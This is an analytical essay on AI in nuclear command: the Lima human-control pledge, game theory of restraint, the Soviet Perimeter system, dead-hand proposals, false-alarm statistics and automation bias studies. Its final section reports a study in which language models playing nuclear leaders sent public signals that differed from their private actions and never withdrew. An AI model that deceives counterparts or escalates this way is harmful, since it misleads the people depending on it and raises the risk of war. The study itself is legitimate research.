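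There is little evidence of what militaries are actually doing. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. That fits the argument, but a secret launch system would be very unlikely to appear in a published request.

Some evidence suggests that leaders might want to automate launch in a crisis. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist, runs crisis games in which players face a threat to their nuclear command. In many of them, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, players who feared a total breakdown of command wanted to automate their nuclear launch capability completely. The games are short and stressful, players rarely worked out how such a system would operate, and none had spent decades gaining the power they were giving up,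 as a real leader might have. Still, the result suggests that reluctance to give up control depends partly on being at peace. A leader who expects to die within the hour may care less about keeping control and more about retaliating. Outside such a crisis, *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) suggests that moral unease about delegating launch to computers may also discourage automation.

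### Three games with different dangers

Whether an agreement is needed depends on how the four payoffs compare. The table gives three illustrative cases, all with R = 0, b = 10 when the other side shows restraint, and L = 1,000,000.

| Case | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint is best whatever the other does | 0 | −90 | −190 | −100 |
| Assurance game | 0 | −90 | −200 | −250 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a small temptation | 0 | 2 | −6 | −8 |

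The top row continues the earlier example. If the rival restrains, a state gets 0 by restraining and −90 by automating. If the rival automates, the state gets −100 by restraining and −190 by automating. Restraint is better in both cases, so the state would hold back without any agreement, although it would still strongly prefer that its rival hold back too.

In the assurance game, the rival's system also makes the state fear a sudden attack. Suppose this fear lowers the state's payoff by another 150, and that a launch system of its own would remove the fear. The state then does better to hold back if its rival does (0 against −90), but to automate if its rival automates (−200 against −250). Two states that both want to hold back may still automate because neither trusts the other. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a 36 percent chance that its rival will too.

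Copying a rival's system would not help if the danger is that the rival's system will malfunction, because nobody can deter a malfunction. It would make sense only if the rival's AI might order a deliberate first strike that the threat of automatic retaliation could prevent. The top row therefore better describes two states with secure forces, at least if their leaders think the matter through. Frightened leaders may not, and Shanahan warns that even the perception that a state was reducing human oversight could be destabilizing.

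An assurance game is fairly easy to solve if one player can move first. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that the second player does best to cooperate after seeing the first cooperate, and the first can count on that. This makes the American pledge of 2022 look sensible, but the pledge helps only to the extent that China can see or believe that the United States is keeping it.

The bottom row is for a safer machine, with a 1 in 125,000 chance of an accident each year. The harm from accidents is now 8 and the benefit is still 10, so each state gains 2 by automating, whatever the other does. But when both automate, each also faces the accident risk from the other's machine and ends up at −6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If accidents are the only harm one side's system does to the other, it arises only when the yearly chance of an accident is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000. With still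 safer machines, both governments would be better off if both automated, so they would have no reason to agree not to.

### Keeping the promise year after year

If two players face a prisoner's dilemma only once, both defect. But the two governments face this dilemma every year, so each can make its future restraint depend on what the other does. *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes a "grim strategy" in which a player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever.

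Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. If both sides keep restraining, the government gets R every year:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

If it defects, it gets T once and P in every later year, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when:

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives:

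δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Suppose R = 4 and P = 1 on a new scale. With a temptation of T = 5, the condition is δ ≥ 1/4, the same as for the prisoner's dilemma in the table. With T = 10, it is δ ≥ 2/3. A government that counts next year half as much as this year (δ = 1/2) would get a total of 8 from lasting restraint. Defecting would give it 6 if T is 5, but 11 if T is 10, so it would keep the first agreement and break the second.

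The political scientist Axelrod (2000) calls this effect of later rounds the "shadow of the future". The weight δ falls if a government is impatient, and also if it doubts that the agreement will last. American presidents change at least every eight years, and Beijing has suspended arms talks over Taiwan, so neither side can be very sure that the other will still be bound by the agreement in ten years. An agreement can survive a good deal of this doubt if the temptation to break it is small.

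S does not appear in the condition, so under the grim strategy a large exposure does not make cheating more attractive, though it may stop a government from joining an agreement. The derivation assumes that the other side notices a defection within a year and then responds, which is doubtful for software. The punishment must also be believable. In a prisoner's dilemma, automating in response is believable because P is better than S. In the top row of the table, it is not believable because the punisher would only hurt itself, but the threat is unnecessary in that case.

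### Is the promise empty?

If neither side wants to automate launch, a promise not to do it seems worthless. Ford calls the Lima statement "low-hanging fruit", and Biden and Xi found it easy because they would never have considered automating launch, according to AI Frontiers. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, came close to admitting this. He said the statement did not come from any concern that either country was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons*. He called the statement "a good place to start".

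Four months before Lima, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) judged a formal pact on keeping humans in the nuclear loop "highly implausible". Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of unofficial US-China talks with laying the groundwork, though Brookings convened those talks and has some reason to rate them highly. But the difficulty was diplomatic, and a promise can be hard to negotiate even if it requires nothing of either military.

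One reply is that each government knows its own intentions but has to guess the other's. The Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?* took China's refusal to discuss a ban as a sign that China would automate launch. That inference has no basis once China's president has publicly agreed to human control. Such reassurance matters most in an assurance game, where suspicion alone can cause both sides to defect. But a government that planned to automate would make the same promise, because it would also want its rival to hold back. The statement can correct a misreading of China's refusal, but it should not persuade anyone who already thinks Beijing is lying.

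The better reply is that technology could later raise b, for instance if AI made submarines easier to find, or lower a. Either change might make a later leader want to break a promise that is easy to keep today. Kahn (2022), a defense researcher, proposed a joint declaration in *Mending the "Broken Arrow"* for roughly this reason. Human confirmation of a launch had been standard practice for decades, so states could write it down before the technology matured without conceding anything. Shanahan likewise expects that without agreements or norms a state will become more likely to put AI directly into its nuclear command.

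Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the worry that technology will outrun such a promise is overstated, because militaries absorb new technology slowly. An agreement made now could apply for years while the capabilities are still changing. The unsigned Lima statement binds a successor only weakly, but a new leader who wanted an automated system would still have to contradict a public promise or hide the project from people who might reveal it. That may be enough when the temptation is small. Kahn also sees an advantage in governments being able to revise a declaration as technology changes, but this would make it easier to drop just when keeping it meant giving something up.

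Supporters also hope that an easy promise will lead to harder ones. In April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* proposed an official dialogue on military AI that would build on the Lima statement. So far, the record gives this hope only modest support. China Books Review's *Before parity* calls human control of nuclear weapons perhaps the most important commitment the Biden administration obtained, but counts just one official dialogue on AI in that period, held before Lima. The regular talks agreed in 2026 deal with other subjects, so the unwritten Shenzhen understanding is the best sign that the promise has led to anything further.

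In *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Mennesson and Harjani (2025) consider limits on AI in the rest of the nuclear command system unrealistic for now. A smaller next step would be to define what the existing promise covers. Su and colleagues find broad agreement on human control but no clear definition of which actions must stay under it.

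## When could an automated launch system look worth having?

A government gains little from an automated launch system if its missiles would survive a first strike and someone would still be alive to order their launch. Leaders who doubt this have more to gain, and Soviet leaders built the Perimeter system because they doubted it. Automation might also help a government win a crisis in which nobody has attacked its nuclear forces, because an enemy may take a threat more seriously if no human can call it off.

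### Perimeter and the people left in it

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) gathers recollections from Soviet and American nuclear planners. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said that until the mid-1980s he firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first. Vitalii Kataev, who worked on defense for the Communist Party leadership, pointed to the Pershing II, an American missile stationed in Western Europe. It could not reach most Soviet missiles, so he reasoned that its only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

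Building more missiles would not have solved this problem, because the missiles could have survived with nobody left to order their launch. Launching on warning solved only part of it. Korobushin said an order took 13 seconds to get from Moscow to the launch sites, but a leader still had to be alive and willing to act on a warning. Perimeter covered the case in which the leaders waited too long or never got a warning.

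Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the system from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. With some details from other accounts, it worked like this:

1. In a crisis, the general staff, the top military body, sends a message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, so the station can now launch them without the general staff.
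2. Sensors register signs of nuclear explosions. Korobushin named light, radioactivity and blast pressure.
3. The equipment tests the link to the general staff. If the link works and no further signs of attack arrive for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, since living commanders can still order retaliation, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*.
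4. If there have been explosions and the link is dead, the station puts together a launch order with the complete codes. A buried antenna transmits it to command rockets as far as 600 miles away.
5. The command rockets take off and, during a flight of about thirty minutes, broadcast the order to the missile fields. The missiles launch without any action by their crews.

The Soviet military tested this chain on 13 November 1984. A command rocket took off from a test site at Kapustin Yar and passed the launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, which looked like an ordinary test. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), which credits Colonel Valery Yarynich with getting the troubled system to work.

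The witnesses disagree about what a human had to do before the station sent the order. Korobushin said nobody needed to push a button. Kataev also described a trigger that worked from sensors alone once the leaders had released a block, according to the summary of his interview in *Dead Hand Revealed* (Rijmenants, 2010). Blair mentions a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures", which could mean anything from throwing a switch to deciding on nuclear war. In IEEE Spectrum's version, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, perhaps a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer, and that person decided. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) puts three officers in the bunker.

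Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger. Two senior officials approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected it, and it never went into service. According to Surikov, Akhromeyev acted on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted. Korobushin himself had told Hines and colleagues that the system existed, nine months before Surikov spoke to Hines.

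Surikov's version deserves some weight because engineers rarely make up a failure of their own project. It also fits the accounts that describe an officer in the bunker, if the command rockets went into service without the fully automatic trigger. In that case, Perimeter was not strictly an automated launch system, and Soviet leaders left the last decision to a human even though they feared a first strike and their engineers had offered them automatic retaliation.

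An officer in the bunker would have had less evidence than Petrov, who could compare the satellite warning with radars that showed no missiles. The officer would have had sensors reporting explosions, a dead line to Moscow and a job that existed only for this situation.

When Hines asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system, Korobushin replied that it was normally switched off and that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis. This makes an accident very unlikely in an ordinary year, though Blair thought the risk clearly rose in a crisis. A mistaken launch would require both signs of an explosion and a broken link to the leadership, but a single nuclear explosion, from a limited strike or an accident, could cause both while the leaders were alive and trying to stop the war.

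Perimeter may also have made some accidents less likely. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who found that the Soviets built it partly "to deter themselves". A leader who received an unclear warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. Nuclear explosions are much harder to detect by mistake than incoming missiles. For a leader who would otherwise have launched on the warning, the added risk a in the earlier formula, b − a × L, could therefore be negative. This is the best argument for such a system, but it applies only to a government that would otherwise launch on warning, and a secure submarine force would also let that government wait.

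The United States dealt with the same danger by relying on people. Blair reports that from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These are nearly the conditions that activated Perimeter. A government that fears losing its leaders can therefore arrange to retaliate without a machine, so the benefit of automation is only what it adds beyond delegating authority to a few trusted generals.

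### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Perimeter was informally called the Dead Hand. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed that the United States consider its own automated system. Both had worked on nuclear weapons in government or the military, and their main worry was that the United States would have too little time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, while missiles from submarines take about 15 minutes. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might hit six minutes after launch.

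Under the proposed system, the president would choose a response to each kind of attack in advance. AI would then detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. Perimeter was relatively cautious because it waited for nuclear explosions. This system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, so it could launch on a false alarm.

Lowther and McGiffin listed three alternatives to an automated launch system. The United States could put missiles on trucks and trains so that more of them survived a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was coming, or station missiles close to its adversaries to frighten them into arms control. They didn't insist on any of the four options. Mobile missiles would make launching quickly less important, which weakens the case for automation.

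The response was mostly hostile. Shanahan, then still at the Pentagon, was keen on military AI in general, but he immediately answered "No. We do not", according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019).

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, disputed that leaders' time to respond to an attack was shrinking. A hypersonic glider, which a long-range missile carries up and releases, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary warhead, so it gives leaders more time. Russia's nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, cannot get near Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles from submarines off the coast do threaten Washington, but they have for decades. O'Brien also doubted that AI could handle the data of a real war, in which an enemy feeds the sensors false information beforehand and destroys many of them once the fighting starts. His remedies are modest: mobile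 command posts, sealed instructions aboard submarines, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air.

Horowitz told Field that a secure second strike makes speed less important. Lowther and McGiffin object that a second strike comes only after a first one has landed. That is true, but an automated launch would not stop the incoming missiles either.

Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics demanded perfection from AI while tolerating stress and groupthink in people. Five years after the original article, he and McGiffin made a firmer proposal in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A newly elected president would meet with advisers in peacetime and choose a response for each of many scenarios. In manual mode, the system would show the president that choice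 during an attack. In automatic mode, it would carry out the choice, and the president could tell the enemy that this mode was on. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree on each assessment, and a human would step in if they disagreed.

Lowther and McGiffin believe that this avoids giving AI authority over the decision, but the president would have decided only how to respond to a certain kind of Russian attack, leaving the software to decide whether one had happened. Requiring the algorithms to agree helps only if they fail in different ways. Developers would have to train them on much the same invented attacks, and the data from the 1979 training tape would probably have fooled them all if each had received it.

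Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, drew the opposite conclusion from the same time pressure. He proposed an option to delay the response, which he thought would make everyone safer.

### Automated threats in three surveys

A threat to use nuclear weapons for anything short of survival is hard to believe if the other side can retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that automation could make such a threat more believable, because a computer won't hold back from a suicidal launch unless somebody has programmed it to. They tested this on British citizens and members of Parliament.

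The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. He threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

Respondents read one of two versions. In the ordinary version, Putin will make the final decision. In the automated version, he has announced that an AI system will make that decision, launching by itself if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed his red line, and said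 whether they would support Britain in crossing it.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | about 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | higher with automation | about 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing the line | lower with automation | no significant difference | about 9 points lower with automation |
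| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | over 13 points higher with automation | higher with automation | no significant difference |

In study 1, 20 percent of readers of the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of readers of the ordinary one. Still, between 42 and 47 percent supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to make people more afraid of Russia, more willing to pay for defense and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. They found no significant effect on any of these, perhaps because an ordinary nuclear threat already alarmed people so much.

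Study 2 left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. Automation again made nuclear use seem more likely. A follow-up article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), reports a difference of over 13 points among more than 1,000 citizens, presumably from this study. But the effect on willingness to back down was too imprecise to distinguish from chance, though it was in the expected direction. The clearer effect in study 1 may have depended on telling people bluntly that a computer would decide.

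Each MP in study 3 read both versions, in random order, because 117 people were too few to divide into groups. The automated threat made them less willing to cross the line (p ≈ 0.02), but they didn't think it made nuclear use any more likely. This is odd, since in theory people back down mainly because they find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought voters would more easily forgive a retreat from an unprecedented danger. Reading both versions may also have shown the MPs what the researchers were comparing, and some may have answered accordingly. Earlier research supports having each person read both versions, but such a small sample leaves room for doubt.

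Only study 1 found both main effects the theory predicts. Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent" and accept that the MPs' unchanged estimates suggest a limited incentive to automate.

### From a survey to a crisis

The scenario assumes that Russia has already proved its system exists, which is its hardest problem. No government would show its enemies the source code, because they could search it for weaknesses, and any government could lie about having such a system. In their follow-up, Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a threat could work even if the enemy thought the system only might be real. But the surveys did not vary how sure respondents were that it existed, so they provide no evidence for this. If the effect shrank in proportion to belief, people who thought the claim had a 30 percent chance of being true would raise their estimates by about 4 points rather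 than 12.3.

A government cannot coerce anyone with an automated launch system it keeps secret, so if it had promised human control, it would have to break that promise in public to use the system as a threat. The Soviets wanted Perimeter for retaliation, and according to The Dish they hid it partly because they feared the Americans would find a way to disable it.

The machine in the Estonian scenario would also be far more dangerous to its owner than Perimeter. It would launch when sensors detected strike aircraft, whereas Perimeter would launch only after nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with Moscow had been lost. Even if the machine never misidentified a radar track, it would start a nuclear war whenever NATO refused to back down.

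A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the ordinary threat gives a 50 percent chance that NATO stays out, and the automated threat raises it to 59 percent. Suppose also that Putin would not really carry out the ordinary threat. Let V be the value to him of keeping NATO out of Estonia, and L his loss from the war the machine would start. Switching from the ordinary threat to the automated one then changes his expected result by:

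0.09 × V − 0.41 × L

This is positive only if V is more than about 4.5 times L. The nine-point figure comes from the MPs, whose opinions are not the same as NATO's decisions, so this calculation is only an illustration. Still, a sane leader would not switch the machine on unless it changed far more minds than it did in the surveys.

Announcing an automated launch system but leaving it off would be much safer than turning it on. If the enemy backs down because of the claim, a false claim works as well as a true one, at least until somebody finds out. A state that hopes to coerce its rivals therefore has more reason to say it has such a system than to have one. The bluff could still do harm if a rival believed it and built a real system in response, as can happen in an assurance game.

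The results may not apply to countries other than Russia. British respondents know that Putin has made nuclear threats before, and some may have heard of Perimeter. The same announcement from a government with no history of nuclear threats or automated launch systems might convince fewer people.

### Which governments might be tempted

In their follow-up, Schwartz and Horowitz expect the temptation to automate launch to be greatest for governments that fear a strike on their leaders or a rapid defeat by conventional forces, or that are already losing on the battlefield. They add that outsiders may find a claim of automation more believable from an autocrat known to distrust his own military.

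Russia fits the coercive case best. It has made nuclear threats over Ukraine and has not publicly promised to keep humans in control. According to Lowther and McGiffin, Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, has said that Perimeter works and has been improved. Russia has less need for automation to ensure it can retaliate, because it has mobile missiles and submarines. Automation would become more tempting if Russia's army were losing and its leaders thought a believable threat was their last chance to avoid defeat.

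North Korea has the strongest reason to worry that it could not retaliate after an attack, because its arsenal is small, its enemy is much stronger and its command depends on one leader. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces orders an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the command of those forces, though this could mean officers following a plan rather than a computer. Greene (2023), in *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided*, imagines a future North Korea whose missiles may fire once sensors detect the shock wave of an attack. The scenario illustrates the incentive but is not evidence of actual North Korean plans. A poor country would also struggle to build reliable sensors, so an automated system would carry a large risk of accident as well as a large benefit.

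Pakistan has very little warning time, and India's conventional forces are stronger than its own. It could ensure retaliation without new software by giving officers in the field authority to launch, but one of them might launch on their own initiative. Pakistan's past also gives it little reason to expect coercion to work. In 1999 it sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, and scholars who doubt the value of nuclear threats count this as a failure.

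Schwartz and Horowitz expect China's arsenal to reach around 1,500 warheads by 2035. A larger force is harder to destroy in a first strike, especially if China spreads it over more silos, trucks and submarines, so automation would have less benefit. But more warheads don't protect the leaders. If only Xi can order a launch, killing him or cutting his communications could prevent the launch of 1,500 warheads as easily as today's 600. The Soviet Union built Perimeter even though it already had many thousands of warheads.

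The United States can influence this fear. Lowther and McGiffin claim that after it learned of Perimeter, it signaled through its nuclear doctrine that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. Stationing American missiles a few minutes' flight from Beijing would probably do more to make a dead hand attractive to China than any improvement in AI would.

Taiwan is the obvious case in which China might use an automated launch system for coercion. Threatening to launch nuclear weapons automatically if the United States intervened would contradict China's policy of no first use. China would also have little need for such a threat while its conventional forces were winning, but it could become more tempting if an invasion were failing.

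A move towards launch on warning has mixed effects on the case for an automated launch system. A state that can launch before the enemy's missiles land has less need of a system that retaliates afterwards. Yet the Soviet Union had both, so its leaders evidently still wanted a backup. Launch on warning also leaves a leader only minutes to decide, and Lowther and McGiffin's argument starts from that shortage of time. A government in this position could hand the decision to a machine, but it could also use AI to assess the warning faster. Faster assessment would give Xi more time while leaving the decision with him.

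## Why is restraint harder for AI that only warns or advises?

Software that assesses warnings takes over work that people and older computers already do, sometimes badly, so it could make accidental war more or less likely. A government that gives it up may lose something it wants and even end up less safe.

In the earlier formula for the gain from defection, b − a × L, this means that a can be negative. Suppose b is still 10 and L is still 1,000,000. If new warning software raised the yearly chance of an accidental war by 1 in 50,000, a state that broke a ban on it would lose 10. If the software lowered that chance by 1 in 50,000, the state would gain 30, and its rival would gain 20 because an accidental war would hit both. A ban on software that lowers the risk would therefore stop each side from doing something that protects the other. But nobody knows in advance whether their software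 will raise or lower the risk, and the officers who want it will tend to assume it will lower it.

### What the two militaries are pursuing

American officials say openly that they want AI for warning and advice. General Cotton told senators that Strategic Command would use it to speed up decisions, and he has also mentioned automating data collection and sharing data faster with allies (Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). He has admitted that the military needs more research on how errors might spread from one AI model to another. Fujimoto and Benz name Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen Hamilton among the companies developing AI for the Pentagon's plan to link its command networks.

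Results in conventional war help explain the interest. The Maven Smart System combines data from many sources to find targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people in an American army corps used it to match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the invasion of Iraq. In the recent war against Iran, it reportedly gave commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. None of this involved nuclear warning, but it makes a promise to keep AI out of it look like a large sacrifice.

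Chinese officials have said much less. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. Three months earlier, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should stay under human control. Neither man described what AI China's own nuclear forces use, at least in the accounts in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

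Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI tools into nuclear command, but gives no source. A year earlier, Shanahan had seen no evidence that any state intended to do so directly. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, calls the evidence nascent at best. It is fair to say that the United States has declared an interest in AI for decision support and that China wants AI for conventional war. We can only guess whether Chinese missile warning uses machine learning.

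### A human who decides with nothing to go on

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin imagines a chain of command in which the national leader is the only human. Software processes satellite and radar data, concludes that an attack is under way, and gives the leader a high-confidence recommendation, and the leader then decides. This would satisfy both a promise to keep a human in the loop and Britain's promise of political control. But everything the leader knows about the attack comes from the same system that recommends how to respond.

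Today a president who is told of an attack can ask an officer whether the radars confirm what the satellites detected, and whether anything odd happened that morning. The answers may include a fact missing from the warning. In Lin's chain, the president could only question the software, whose answers would come from the same data. The president could still refuse the recommendation, but would have no basis for telling a mistaken one from a correct one.

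A warning chain without people also has nobody to stop a false warning before it reaches the leader, as Petrov did. Horowitz fears that a government that fully trusted its software might employ fewer watch officers. It might also keep them, but they might stop thinking for themselves, which would be harder to notice from outside.

Advice about how to respond raises a similar problem. Kimball worries that an algorithm will give commanders under pressure a menu of options that leaves out more creative solutions. Human planners write such menus too, and a president with six minutes left to decide is unlikely to think of a better option. But someone can at least ask a human planner why an option is missing.

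### How often would an alarm be real?

Suppose that each time a warning system assesses its data, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that an attack is under way. The system detects 99 percent of attacks, and when there is no attack, it raises a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time. Even with that accuracy, only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real.

This happens because there are so many more occasions without an attack. In 10 million assessments there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so 99 of roughly 10,099 alarms would be real. If p is the prior chance of an attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

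P(attack | alarm) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The next table changes one thing at a time. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Change from the starting case | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The system detects every attack | 1% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 9% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.001% | 50% |
| A crisis raises the prior chance of attack to 1 in 100 | 91% |
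| A second, independent sensor with the same error rates agrees | 91% |
| The second sensor agrees, but 1 in 100 false alarms comes from a fault that affects both | 47% |

These numbers partly support using AI. If machine learning cut the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, officers would face 1,000 false alarms instead of 10,000, and each alarm would be nine times as likely to be real. Detecting real attacks better would matter little by comparison. The most useful software would be very good at recognising sunlight and auroras, and a ban would prevent its use. Developers could also test how well it does this on real data, since the sensors record more on every day without an attack.

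But even at 9 percent, ten out of eleven alarms are false, and a leader who hears that the system is "99 percent accurate" may think an alarm is 99 percent certain to be real. The software's own confidence scores can contain the same error. If half of its training examples are simulated attacks and its developers don't correct for this, the software calculates its confidence as if attacks were as common as quiet days, and reports 99.9 percent confidence in an alarm that has a 1 percent chance of being real.

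Correcting the error requires the true value of p, which nobody knows and which changes with politics. An alarm that would almost certainly be false on an ordinary day might well be real during a crisis over Taiwan, even though the software is the same. Estimating p means judging what the other government intends, and Lin considers such judgments inherently risky to give to AI.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of a shared fault. If one AI model processed both satellite and radar data, the two systems would no longer check each other independently, because a single flaw in the model could produce a false alarm and then confirm it. In the example, one shared fault in every hundred false alarms is enough to cut the chance that a confirmed alarm is real from 91 percent to 47 percent.

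### Do officers trust the machine too much?

Kahn and colleagues tested automation bias in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds per picture to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After most answers, they received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source was described as extensively tested or still in testing. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

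In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These shares appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, based on the researchers' statistical model.

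Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference. Cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice rounds compared with the public's 52 percent, which is close to guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, the cadets still did better after the researchers controlled for practice scores.

Both groups also failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, though this finding is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count these failures as "algorithm aversion", or distrust of a machine that is right, but they include anyone who did not switch answers. Their analysis covers 516 cadet trials. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and AI advice in 44 percent of those rounds would produce about 519 trials. So the analysis seems to cover nearly every easy round with AI advice, including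 those in which the cadet already had the right answer and no reason to switch.

For nuclear warning, the experiment is only mildly reassuring. Its participants were students with only a tiny amount of course credit at stake. They could check the advice by looking at the picture, which the leader in Lin's chain could not do. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine raised no alarm. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told their adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent against 4.6), although the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random. A general's assurance that the software has passed its tests might have the same effect on a watch officer.

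Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This is a problem for early warning, because operators of better software go longer without seeing it fail and are less prepared when it does.

Too little trust in software can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had identified the plane correctly, but the crew rejected the identification. Horowitz expects militaries to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. He thinks a little too much distrust might be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias. Missile-warning operators would see very few real alarms, so they could take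 a long time to learn how far to trust the software.

Saltini and Pan want governments to put numbers on such risks, as regulators do for nuclear reactors. Engineers would draw an event tree, which traces how one failure could lead to another, and multiply the probabilities along each branch. Suppose warning software gives a false alarm once in a hundred years. Other systems fail to correct it one time in a hundred, officers fail to catch it one time in a hundred, and the leader acts on it one time in ten. The yearly chance of an accidental launch along this branch is then 1 in 10 million, which is the ceiling Saltini and Pan suggest for all branches together. If officers came to rely on the software and missed half of the false alarms that reached them, the chance would rise to 1 in 200,000, even though the number of humans in the loop stayed the same.

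They admit that this method handles human and organisational failures poorly, and those failures matter most here. If nobody can calculate the risk with any confidence, they argue, governments would at least learn that promising human control had not shown their systems to be safe.

### Language models in simulated crises

Military staffs might also use language models to summarise intelligence or draft options. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told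 it was an accident.

In the King's College London study, no model ever gave in or withdrew, even when it was losing badly, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats led the opponent to escalate more often than to comply. Deadlines also strongly affected who won. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three quarters with one. The study is the source of the 95 percent figure that AI Frontiers cites for nuclear use, but Payne describes strategic nuclear war, the top of the scale, as rare.

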